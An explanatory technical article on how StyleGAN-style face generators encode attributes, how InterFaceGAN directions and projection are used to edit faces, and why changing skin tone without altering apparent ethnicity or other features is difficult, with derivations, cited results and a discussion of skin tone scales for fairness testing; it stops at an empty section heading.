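# Whether GAN latent directions can change skin tone or ethnicity without changing other facial features

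## How a face generator stores attributes and why they come out mixed

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. Trained on tens of thousands of portrait photographs, it produces portraits of people who do not exist. It makes each face from a list of numbers, and a small, systematic change to those numbers can make the face look older, make it smile, or darken its skin.

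People testing a face recognition program for fairness may want to know whether it works less well on dark skin, and for that they would like pairs of pictures that differ only in skin tone. Such pairs are rare among photographs of real people, since two people with different skin also differ in hair, bone structure, clothes and lighting. An edited face could fill the gap, provided that the edit leaves the rest of the face alone. A generator might be able to change skin tone without changing other features but be unable to do the same with ethnicity, because skin tone is a colour, while ethnicity is a social category that viewers infer from many features, including colour.

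### The generator and its codes

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or one of the generator's, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. The usual training objective is

V = average of log D(x) over real photographs x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z,

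where G is the generator and D the discriminator. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, which makes the whole a zero-sum or "minimax" game, the version that *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) singles out as the easiest to analyse. In the ideal game, with no limit on what either network can compute, play settles when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Real networks carry no such guarantee, because, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the classical conditions for convergence do not hold for them.

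A generator that perfectly matched its training photographs would reproduce how often each combination of features occurs, as well as what faces look like. If grey hair mostly appears with glasses in the photographs, it would mostly appear with glasses in the output, because the training objective doesn't reward separating the two.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN, whose successors most face-editing experiments use. They also collected FFHQ, 70,000 face photographs from the website Flickr, because the older set CelebA-HQ varied less in age, ethnicity and background. StyleGAN passes through three codes on the way to an image:

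- The random code z consists of 512 numbers, each an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).
- The intermediate code w also has 512 numbers. An eight-layer network, the mapping network, computes it from z.
- The style values s steer the individual layers of the network that draws the image. Each layer computes its own set from w.

The drawing network has 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4×4 up to 1024×1024 pixels. It starts from the same fixed pattern for every face, so the differences between faces come from the style values, apart from random noise that places single hairs, freckles and pores. Each layer holds feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a visual feature is strong. StyleGAN first rescales every map to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies it by one style value and adds another.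 The style values set how much each feature counts relative to the others in that layer. The later StyleGAN2 uses a single style value per map. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) counts 9,088 style values in the 1024-pixel version of StyleGAN2, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the step that converts the maps to colours. Some researchers also work with a code called w+, which gives each of the 18 layers a separate w and so has 9,216 numbers.

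Because each layer has its own styles, Karras and colleagues could swap them between two generated faces. When they copied the styles of the coarsest layers (4×4 to 8×8) from face B into face A, the result had B's pose, general hair style, face shape and glasses, but A's colours. Copying the styles of the middle layers (16×16 to 32×32) transferred B's smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Copying those of the finest layers (64×64 and up) transferred mainly B's colour scheme and fine texture.

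The generator sets face shape in its early layers and colour in its late ones, so it may be possible to change skin tone without changing face shape. But the late layers control the colour scheme of the whole image, and changing them may also recolour the hair, eyes and lighting. Apparent ethnicity isn't confined to particular layers, because viewers judge it from face shape, eyes, nose, hair and colour, which the generator sets at every scale.

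An attribute direction is a direction in one of these code spaces along which mainly one visible attribute changes. To edit a face with code z, one moves it along such a direction n, scaled to length 1, which gives the new code z + αn, where α sets the strength of the edit. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Shen, Gu and colleagues found such directions by fitting a flat boundary between, for example, the codes of old and young faces, and taking n perpendicular to it. Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which finds the code whose image best reproduces the photograph, either by adjusting a code until the pixels match or by training an extra network to estimate it. Inversion can itself alter ethnicity. With Progressive GAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN, Shen and colleagues found that it tended to return Western faces even for an "Easterner".

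### What "disentangled" can mean

Researchers call two attributes disentangled when they can vary separately, but they test this in ways that are not equivalent. Some check that the two attribute directions are at right angles, and others check that the attributes are uncorrelated across a large sample of generated faces. Users of an editing tool care instead about getting a clean edit, meaning one where observers see one thing changed and everything else unchanged.

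Shen and colleagues model the score that a classifier gives a face as proportional to n·z, the signed distance of the code z from the boundary. Suppose two attributes have directions n₁ and n₂, and their scores rise at rates λ₁ and λ₂. In the special case where z is standard Gaussian, the covariance of the two scores is λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂), so the scores are uncorrelated exactly when the directions are perpendicular. Measurements on Progressive GAN fit the model fairly well. For age and glasses, the cosine of the angle between the directions was 0.38, and the correlation across 500,000 generated faces was 0.35.

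In w, two attribute scores can have a large covariance even when their directions, n₁ and n₂, are perpendicular. The intermediate code does not follow a Gaussian distribution, and if C is its covariance matrix, the covariance of the scores is λ₁λ₂(n₁·Cn₂).

Shen and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular directions don't always give a clean edit. When they moved faces along the age direction in StyleGAN's w space, the faces acquired glasses as they aged. The standard remedy is projection, which subtracts from the age direction whatever part of it points along the glasses direction. Projection had almost no effect because the two directions were already nearly perpendicular. StyleGAN had learned what the researchers call an "eyeglasses-included age direction".

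This can happen with a code of just two numbers, x and y. Suppose the face gets older as y rises, and the generator draws glasses whenever x is above 1. Suppose it also draws them whenever y is above 2, because nearly all the very old people in the training photographs wore glasses. Few random codes have y above 2, so a classifier would separate faces with and without glasses mostly by x, and its direction for glasses would be roughly at right angles to the direction for age. Raising y from 0 to 3 would still add glasses to a face without them as it made the face older.

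Zero correlation between two attributes does not guarantee that editing one will leave the other unchanged. An edit that darkens the skin might lengthen hair on women and shorten it on men, so the average over all faces would show no change. It might also change features that nobody measured, such as make-up or background. Nor does correlation rule out a clean edit. Older people wear glasses more often than younger people do, but a make-up artist can age an actor without giving him glasses. A correlation across generated faces may therefore accurately reflect the training photographs, while an unintended change during an edit is a fault in the edit. Only comparing the same face before and after can reveal that fault, and only in the features that the observers, whether people or software, attend to.

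### How missing combinations bend the code

Attributes come out mixed even though the generator's input, the random code z, consists of 512 independent random numbers. Karras and colleagues explain this geometrically, using masculinity and hair length as their example. If a training set has short-haired men, short-haired women and long-haired women, but no long-haired men, then a square plot of the faces with masculinity on one axis and hair length on the other has an empty corner. The distribution of z is a round cloud with no such gap, and every point in it has to produce a face that could pass for one of the training photographs. The generator must therefore stretch the cloud over a square with a missing corner. As a result, the lines along which only hair length changes cannot run straight and parallel through z, and have to curve around the place where long-haired men would have been.

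Karras and colleagues state the general requirement that the probability of drawing each combination from z must match its density in the training data. An empty corner is the extreme case. A combination that is rare in the photographs is squeezed into a small part of the cloud, which also distorts the lines around it.

The intermediate code, w, is not subject to this constraint. The mapping network determines its distribution, which can have a corner missing. The network can therefore do much of the bending and leave w comparatively straight. Karras and colleagues hypothesize that training pushes it to do so, because generating realistic images from a straighter code should be easier.

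They tested this with two measures. The first adds up the small perceptual differences between images along a path between two codes, and a smaller total means a smoother space. The second, linear separability, measures how well a flat boundary divides the codes by attribute. They generated 200,000 faces, used classifiers to label 40 attributes, and dropped the least certain half of the faces for each attribute. They then computed how much uncertainty about the label remains when you know which side of the boundary a code falls on. A score of 1 would mean that no uncertainty remains.

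On FFHQ, separability improved from 10.78 in z for the traditional generator to 3.79 in w for the full StyleGAN, and path length fell from 412 to 234. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator made separability in z far worse (170.29) but improved it to 6.52 in w. The mapping network had taken over the bending, much as the argument predicts. The path length results are less clear. With the mapping network and styles but no noise inputs, path length in w was 446, slightly worse than for the traditional generator, and most of the improvement came with the noise inputs. Path length also rose gradually late in training while image quality kept improving, so there may be a trade-off between realism and separation.

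Wu and colleagues later compared StyleGAN2's codes by a different measure, the degree to which each number in a code captures at most one attribute. Out of a maximum of 1, z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and the style values 0.75. They used classifiers for common portrait features such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick, so we can infer little about skin tone from the ranking.

Straightening also has a limit. If w has a missing corner, an edit that moves a face into that corner takes it outside the region the generator was trained to draw. Karras and colleagues point out that w may contain such regions and that the generator renders them badly. This matters for skin because FFHQ and CelebA-HQ both lean towards light skin, as Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) measured in *Beyond Skin Tone*.

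### Why unlabelled photographs cannot pick the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, even a very good learning method cannot find the separate attributes unaided and give each its own number in the code. This holds even if every combination of attributes occurs in the photographs as often as independence would predict.

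Two dimensions are enough to show why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian numbers, and suppose that z₁ controls skin tone and z₂ hair length. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Rotation preserves distance, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and the new pair has the same density as the old one. This means u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussian numbers. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back to z₁ and z₂, and then draw the face as the first generator would. It would produce the same faces with the same frequencies, but raising u₁ alone would change skin tone and hair length together. A method that uses only the images has no basis for preferring one generator to the other, and any code it learns must be entangled with respect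 to at least one of them.

The theorem holds in any number of dimensions above one, for any distribution whose coordinates are independent. It shows that there are infinitely many scrambled codes in which every number depends on every number in the original code. Rotating a uniform distribution changes it, but one can still scramble the code and keep the distribution by converting each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back.

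The result concerns arbitrary data and methods. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues point out that a method's built-in preferences, or inductive biases, may still favour the right solution for the kind of data at hand. StyleGAN's layers, which separate coarse features from fine ones, are one such preference, and Karras and colleagues rely on something like it when they expect w to become less entangled without labels. The rotation also mixes the attributes across the axes without losing any information. In the second generator, a direction that changes only skin tone still exists, running diagonally between u₁ and u₂, and someone with labels for skin tone can find it.

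Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods have preferences good enough to make up for the missing labels. They used six methods, six strengths of the separating penalty, 50 random starting points and seven sets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and rendered cars. All six methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

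A training run that separates attributes by luck is useful only if it can be recognised. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that settings chosen on one data set and reused on another beat randomly chosen settings in about 59% of trials, against 50% expected by chance. Scores that need no labels, such as how well the model reconstructs its images, did not reliably identify the good runs either. These percentages do not carry over to StyleGAN and faces, because the networks and images tested were very different, but the paper's theorem does apply to a GAN with a Gaussian z. The paper also reports that disentanglement metrics do not always agree on which codes are disentangled, which is a difficulty for any model.

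### What happens when attributes go together

Real attributes are usually correlated, which makes the mixing worse. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of foot length and body height. People can easily imagine a tall person with small feet, but a model trained only on the usual combinations may store height and foot length in a single "size" number.

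They prove that, if the true attributes are correlated and the numbers in the code are independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. For Gaussian attributes the reason fits in a few lines. Let skin tone t and hair length h each have variance 1 in the photographs, and suppose for the sake of the example that their correlation is 0.6. A generator with two independent numbers can reproduce this with

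t = z₁ and h = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂.

Hair length then has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and covariance 0.6 with skin tone, as required. A disentangled generator would draw t from one number and h from the other. The two attributes would then be independent, so some combinations would appear far more often in its output than in the photographs, and a GAN's discriminator could detect that surplus. When the attributes are independent, as in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, disentangled and entangled codes fit the data equally well, so training has no basis for choosing between them. When the attributes are correlated, the entangled code fits better, which pushes training toward it.

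Träuble and colleagues measured the effect by training 4,260 autoencoder models on artificial images in which they controlled the correlation between two attributes. They varied its strength through a parameter σ, the spread around a straight line relating the attributes, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They then scored how hard it is to separate a given pair of attributes in each model's code, with higher scores for more entangled pairs.

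| Correlated pair (data set) | σ = 0.2 (strong) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 (weak) | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| First and second degree of freedom (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

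Stronger correlation produced more entanglement on all three data sets, but the increase was more than fourfold on Shapes3D and modest on the other two. The strength of a correlation in the photographs is therefore not enough to predict how badly the code will mix two attributes. Under strong correlation, the models typically used one number for the common trend (larger object, larger angle) and another for deviations from it. Träuble and colleagues also found that the mixed pair did not show up in the standard disentanglement scores, which average over all attributes, so a generator with a good overall score may still mix the two attributes of interest.

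A network can sometimes draw a combination of attributes that was missing from its training set. Träuble and colleagues took a model trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data and gave it images of large objects at small angles, a combination that had zero probability in training. The model reconstructed the images correctly, and their codes continued the pattern of the familiar ones, as if someone had extended the lines of a grid. This may not hold for faces, and the researchers leave open whether their results extend to high-resolution images.

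### What labels can and cannot repair

In the small example above, a clean edit exists despite the mixing. Adding 1 to z₁ and subtracting 0.75 from z₂ raises skin tone by 1 and changes hair length by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Finding this direction requires knowing how both attributes depend on the code, and labels for both attributes provide that information.

A small number of labels may be enough to remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues took their trained models, identified the two numbers that encoded the correlated pair of attributes, and fitted a linear regression to recover the true attributes from them. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on the strongly correlated Shapes3D data dropped from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels it dropped only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 of the other pairs. With the milder correlation (σ = 0.4), 100 labels reduced the score from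 0.26 to 0.10, close to normal.

The linear repair failed in some settings, such as when the code did not confine the correlated pair to two numbers of its own. It also failed for an attribute with no natural order, such as a set of categories, which needed a more flexible, non-linear correction. Ethnic categories have no natural order either, so a single straight direction fits them poorly, whereas skin tone runs from light to dark and it makes sense to change it by degrees.

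Träuble and colleagues got even better results with another kind of supervision, training on pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute, without labeling which one. The models often reached a perfect disentanglement score regardless of the correlation. This would be hard to do for skin tone, because each pair would have to show the same person with two skin tones and everything else unchanged, which is what an editing method is supposed to produce. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions may be impossible for attributes such as sex or race.

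Even with complete labels, training can do damage if it imposes the wrong requirement. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) compared ways of training a code in which each part encodes one labelled attribute. Ordinary supervised training let information leak between the parts. Forcing the parts to be statistically independent hurt performance, because independent parts cannot faithfully represent two correlated attributes. Requiring conditional independence worked. In the running example, this means that among faces of the same skin tone, the skin part of the code should carry no further information about hair length. The two parts may still be correlated across all faces.

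Labels also don't help separate out attributes that nobody labelled. A direction corrected for hair length and gender can still change make-up, camera quality or background. And a label is only as good as the concept behind it, which is a problem for skin.

### Skin tone, race and ethnicity

The words "race" and "ethnicity" overlap in everyday use. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color*, a clinical review, treats both as social constructs. Race sorts people by physical characteristics such as skin colour, hair and facial form, and ethnicity by traditions, language and shared history. Skin type varies widely within every racial and ethnic group and correlates poorly with race. A face generator has no data on anyone's language or history, so an edit can at most change apparent ethnicity, the category that viewers or a classifier assign to the picture.

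*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that many researchers have switched from race to skin tone for fairness testing because racial categories depend on social context and studies apply them inconsistently. Thong and colleagues also note that data on race are subject to privacy protections and often missing, so skin tone is used as a substitute. It is an imperfect substitute, since two groups can share a skin tone and differ in other ways, including where their skin colour falls between red and yellow.

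Thong and colleagues further distinguish a person's true skin colour from the apparent skin colour in a picture, which also depends on illumination and the camera's colour cast. A GAN is trained only on apparent skin colour. A darker cheek in a picture may mean more melanin or dimmer light, so a direction that seems to darken the skin may partly be dimming the lighting.

Two scales dominate the measurement of skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale dates from 1975, when dermatologists needed to choose a safe first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients. Its six types classify skin by how it reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and does not tan, to type VI, which never burns and tans darkly. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the original version was for "persons with white skin", and types V and VI were added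 later for brown and black skin. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* points out that types I to IV reflect the response to ultraviolet light, while types V and VI reflect pigmentation or ethnic origin. Using the scale to label faces by colour therefore also brings a little ethnicity into the labels.

The Monk scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, describes how skin looks. Annotators match a face to one of ten colour swatches. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) explain that ten is a compromise, because the six Fitzpatrick types are too few and lean towards light skin, while the 36 shades of the older von Luschan chart may be more than annotators can tell apart. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) added 42,313 photographs labelled on the Monk scale, showing 3,564 people across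 all ten tones.

Ratings on the Monk scale are still judgements. Schumann and colleagues (Monk among them) photographed 19 people under varied lighting and asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to rate these and other portraits. Photographers within each country agreed well, but the two groups differed significantly on three images. On two of these, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5, while the Americans chose 5 to 7. The combined ratings of trained crowd workers were close to Monk's own, even in difficult light, although raters in different regions again differed systematically.

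So competent raters can differ by one or two steps on the scale when they look at the same unedited photograph, and confirming that an edit shifted skin tone by that much takes many raters from more than one region. Schumann and colleagues also cite evidence that the race or ethnicity a viewer infers from a face influences how dark the skin looks to them. An edit that reshaped only the nose and eyes could therefore change the skin tone rating without changing the colour of any skin pixel.

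## Finding an attribute direction and subtracting another from it

The usual way to find an attribute direction starts from labelled faces, so disagreements over the labels affect the edit. Shen and colleagues developed this method and named it InterFaceGAN. It needs a trained generator, which it leaves unchanged, and a classifier that can score the generated faces. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) applies it to StyleGAN2 to control the age, gender and beards of simulated pedestrians.

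### From scored faces to a direction

Shen and colleagues studied five attributes: pose (whether the head turns left or right), smile, age, gender and glasses. They trained a classifier on the annotations of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. They then sampled 500,000 random codes, generated a face from each, and scored each face with the classifier. They needed this many partly because Progressive GAN rarely generates faces with glasses.

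For each attribute, Shen and colleagues kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left out the 480,000 in between because the classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people. They then fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the codes of 14,000 of the selected faces, each marked "high" or "low". A linear SVM finds the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. Here it used only the 512 numbers of each code, not the images.

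The direction n in the edit z + αn is perpendicular to this boundary. Because n has length 1, the edit raises n·z by exactly α, and the attribute score should rise in proportion.

Shen and colleagues checked the boundaries on the 6,000 selected faces that they had held back, and on the 480,000 they had left out:

| Share of faces on the correct side | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
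| 6,000 held-back faces with extreme scores | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 remaining faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

A straight boundary separates clear cases very well but ordinary ones much less well. Some of the errors in the lower row may come from the classifier, which is least reliable on these faces. Few of these faces have glasses, so a rule that always answered "no glasses" might match the figure for that attribute. Most people's skin tone, like their age, falls somewhere in the middle, so a boundary fitted to very light and very dark faces could be similarly unreliable for the rest.

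The method can be applied to any label. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary, and obtained a "quality" direction that repaired the defects, even though the defects were a mixture of many different faults. The method would also produce a direction for an ethnic category, but that alone would not show that the generator stores ethnicity as a single feature.

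### Why overlapping directions give correlated scores

The covariance formula for the linear model follows from the independence of the numbers in z. Both scores, s₁ = λ₁(n₁·z) and s₂ = λ₂(n₂·z), have mean 0, so their covariance is the average of s₁s₂. Multiplying out s₁s₂ gives a sum of terms that each contain a product zᵢzⱼ. When i and j differ, the average of zᵢzⱼ is 0. When they are the same, it is 1. Only the matching terms survive, which leaves

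covariance of s₁ and s₂ = λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂).

By the same calculation, the variances are λ₁² and λ₂². Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives a correlation of n₁·n₂, which is the cosine of the angle between the directions.

The cosine also measures an edit's side effect on the other attribute. A step of α along n₁ raises the first score by λ₁α and the second by λ₂α(n₁·n₂). If the cosine is 0.5, the second score changes half as much as it would from the same step along n₂.

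In Progressive GAN, the cosine and the measured correlation were close for other pairs as well as for age and glasses:

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Smile and pose are nearly perpendicular to all the other attributes, and the largest overlap involving either one is between smile and gender. Gender, age and glasses overlap heavily, which Shen and colleagues trace to CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. In their pictures, faces edited to look older also tended to become male. The correlations are slightly weaker than the cosines for every pair in the table, as expected if the classifier scores also contain variation that the linear model misses.

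### How far a face can move

Because n has length 1, n·z follows a standard Gaussian distribution when z is a random code. About 95% of random codes lie within 2 units of any boundary, and fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 units away, so training includes almost no codes that far out. Shen and colleagues found that gender edits worked well near the boundary, but that beyond a distance of about 5 the faces no longer resembled the original person. They call this the distance effect. A copy of their software on the model-sharing site Hugging Face moves codes between −3 and 3 by default, well inside that limit.

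Shen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with example images. Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, measured something similar for age in StyleGAN2's w space. They fitted a linear regression to people's ages in years, whereas Shen and colleagues had used a boundary between young and old. They needed only 1,336 training photographs. They then edited 3,494 other faces and measured how much the apparent age could change while a face recognition model still matched at least 75% of the edited faces to the originals.

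How far the edit could change apparent age while preserving identity depended on the recognition model. With IResNet50, the edit could make children look many years older and elderly people many years younger, but it could make children look only slightly younger and elderly people only slightly older. With EdgeFace-S, the limits were wider for every age group, and children's faces could range from an apparent age of 2 to 30. A claim that an edit preserves identity, including a skin tone edit, therefore needs to name the model that judged it. Luevano and colleagues also found that apparent age did not rise in a straight line with the size of the step, and that inversion alone made faces look younger. They could widen the limits by restricting the edit to some of the 512 numbers, chosen for their relation to identity and age.

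Side effects also add up over successive edits. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (2025) applied several edits in a row to the same face, and InterFaceGAN's age edit changed who the person appeared to be. One partial remedy is to rescale the code after each step to keep its distance from the average code constant. Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) do this in a newer kind of face generator in *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*. Rescaling keeps the code from drifting outward, but the code can still end up at a combination of features that was rare in training.

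### Subtracting one direction from another

Suppose one wants to change attribute 1 while keeping attribute 2 fixed, and the cosine between their directions is c = n₁·n₂. Projection replaces n₁ with

p = n₁ − c n₂.

Moving along p doesn't change the second score, as long as the linear model holds, because p·n₂ = c − c = 0. Shen and colleagues subtracted the gender direction from the age direction in this way, so that faces could age without becoming male.

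Keeping two attributes fixed requires accounting for the overlap between them. For example, to add glasses without changing age or gender, subtracting the age part and then the gender part of the original glasses direction would remove some age twice. With the cosines in the table, the result would have a component of 0.38 − 0.38 − 0.52 × 0.49 = −0.25 along the age direction, so faces would get younger as they gained glasses. The code avoids this by solving for both subtractions together. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) extends the idea to grids of faces that vary in several attributes at once, including skin tone.

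Projection lengthens the step needed to change the first score by a given amount. The squared length of p is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², and the code rescales p to length 1. A unit step along the rescaled direction raises the first score by √(1 − c²) times as much as a unit step along n₁, so the same change requires a step 1/√(1 − c²) times as long. This factor is 1.17 for gender and glasses, which have a cosine of 0.52. It is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1, because almost nothing is left of n₁ after the subtraction.

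Shen and colleagues did not test skin tone or race, so these numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose one direction represents skin tone, another separates one ethnic category from all others, and a face starts on the skin tone boundary. An editor wants the change in skin tone that a step of 2.5 along the skin tone direction would give.

- If the cosine is 0.5, the plain edit also shifts the ethnicity score by as much as a step of 1.25 along its own direction. Projection prevents this at the price of a step of 2.9, which is still within the range of ordinary codes.
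- If the cosine is 0.9, the plain edit shifts the ethnicity score by the equivalent of 2.25, nearly as much as the skin tone score. The projected edit needs a step of 5.7. Only about one random code in a hundred million lies that far out in a given direction, so the face would probably stop looking like the same person.

The step is longer because the requested face is unusual. If skin tone and ethnicity scores have a correlation of 0.9, the skin tone score varies only 0.44 times as much among faces with the same ethnicity score as it does among all faces, so a change in skin tone that is ordinary in the whole population is extreme within that group.

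There is a further problem with subtracting ethnicity in particular, because skin colour is part of what people and classifiers judge it by. Suppose the first number in a code sets skin tone, the second sets face shape, and the ethnicity score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The direction (1, 0) already changes skin tone and nothing else. Subtracting the ethnicity direction from it gives

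(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

Subtracting an ethnicity direction from a skin-tone direction that changes only skin tone produces a new direction that darkens the skin but also changes the face shape, because other features must change to keep the ethnicity score constant. An editor who wants to change only skin tone would do better to subtract directions for specific features, such as nose shape or hair length, than one for ethnicity, which already includes skin tone.

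### What else ends up in the direction

Projection can remove only attributes that somebody has thought of, labelled, and found to vary roughly in a straight line. Its success also depends on the latent space. In StyleGAN's w space, for example, it could not remove glasses from the age direction. Shen and colleagues found that long edits worked better in w than in z, but that projection made the results in z more appealing.

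The direction also reflects the classifier's biases, since the boundary separates the faces that the classifier scored high from those it scored low. If the classifier partly relies on dim lighting to recognise dark skin, the direction will tend to dim the lighting. The choice of label matters even more. *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) used race labels to fit a boundary in StyleGAN's input space for each demographic group, then described the resulting direction as leading to "darker skin" faces. A boundary fitted to race labels can reflect any feature that differs between the groups, including the shape of the eyes or nose, so calling it a skin tone direction is unwarranted unless those features are checked separately.

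Even with perfect labels, an SVM can give a misleading direction, because the direction that best separates two groups may differ from the one that changes only the attribute. Suppose that in a latent code, the number a sets how dark the face looks in the image and b sets how dim the lighting is, so the darkness of the skin itself is a − b. Raising a alone darkens the skin without changing the lighting. But a − b best separates dark skin from light skin, so the direction perpendicular to the SVM's boundary is (1, −1). Moving along it raises a and lowers b, which darkens the skin and brightens the lighting. The edit changes the lighting because the classifier has to account for lighting to be accurate.

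Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*, and recommend subtracting the average code of the examples without the attribute from the average code of those with it. In the lighting example, this gives the correct direction, (1, 0), if lighting is unrelated to skin tone in the sample. To test the two approaches, they added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they knew the true direction. Across three data sets and every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, but the SVM separated the groups better.

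These were not face generators, and in a GAN's z space the two methods should produce similar directions, because random codes spread equally in all directions. In w they can differ. If the dark-skinned people in the sample tend to appear in dimmer photographs, the difference of averages will also include lighting, and the edit will change it along with skin tone.

Garibi and colleagues compared the SVM with the difference of averages in a system that encodes a person's face as a set of tokens, which a text-to-image model can use to draw that person in new scenes. The SVM did better on subtle edits such as rosy cheeks, and the difference of averages on large ones such as baldness or a beard. They explain that for a large change, the SVM may rely on the few numbers that best distinguish the groups and ignore the rest of what has to change. They based the comparison on example images, so it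 is weak evidence for preferring either method for skin tone, where an edit might be subtle or large.

Their procedure also shows why skin tone is hard to isolate. To find the tokens that control the lips, they paste another person's lips into a photograph and see which tokens change. This doesn't work for skin tone, which covers the whole face, so they choose tokens from which a linear classifier can predict the skin tone label. But these tokens may predict skin tone partly through other features correlated with it.

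### Taking the other attributes into account from the start

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit many directions together and penalize any that are not perpendicular to each other, whereas projection corrects a direction after it has been fitted. They tested this in two image classifiers with CelebA's 40 attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, initially had similar directions, so adding a necktie to a face could also add a moustache. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular and still distinguished faces with and without each attribute nearly as well as before.

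A very large penalty weight would make the directions perpendicular, but they would no longer correspond to the attributes. The penalty can also be stronger for chosen pairs of directions, which would suit an editor worried mainly about one overlap. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) trains a separate network to make the edits instead of using directions, because directions are often not perpendicular.

In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) combine projection with an earlier conditioning step. They edit facial expressions in a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that has its own encoder and so doesn't need a separate inversion method. Their attributes are action units, the standard codes for individual facial movements such as raising the inner eyebrow. People often make several of these movements together, so a simple linear direction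 for one tends to produce others as well. In the conditioning step, the model is given the labels for the other movements while it learns the direction for the desired one. This lets it attribute to the other movements the changes that belong to them. For attributes that their expression data didn't label, such as glasses, they use projection with directions taken from CelebA.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the edited faces with real photographs of the same people making the intended expression, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.8125 for the plain directions, 0.8233 with conditioning, and 0.8300 with both conditioning and projection, with standard errors of about 0.003. The gain is small, though the effect on unwanted movements is easier to see in their example images. Conditioning left a slight, anatomically plausible link between raising the cheeks and pulling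 up the corners of the mouth, and projection removed it. The researchers warn that projection can weaken an edit when two attributes overlap, and they choose which attributes to subtract by trial and error.

They also warn against conditioning on anything that the target attribute helps to cause. Their example is the label "surprised", which depends partly on whether the eyebrows are raised. Apparent ethnicity likewise depends partly on skin tone. If a classifier assigns people to a category by both skin tone and face shape, people in that category with less typical skin tones will tend to have more typical face shapes. A skin tone direction fitted with ethnicity labels held constant would reflect this inverse correlation and change face shape along with skin tone.

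## Single style channels and trained editors

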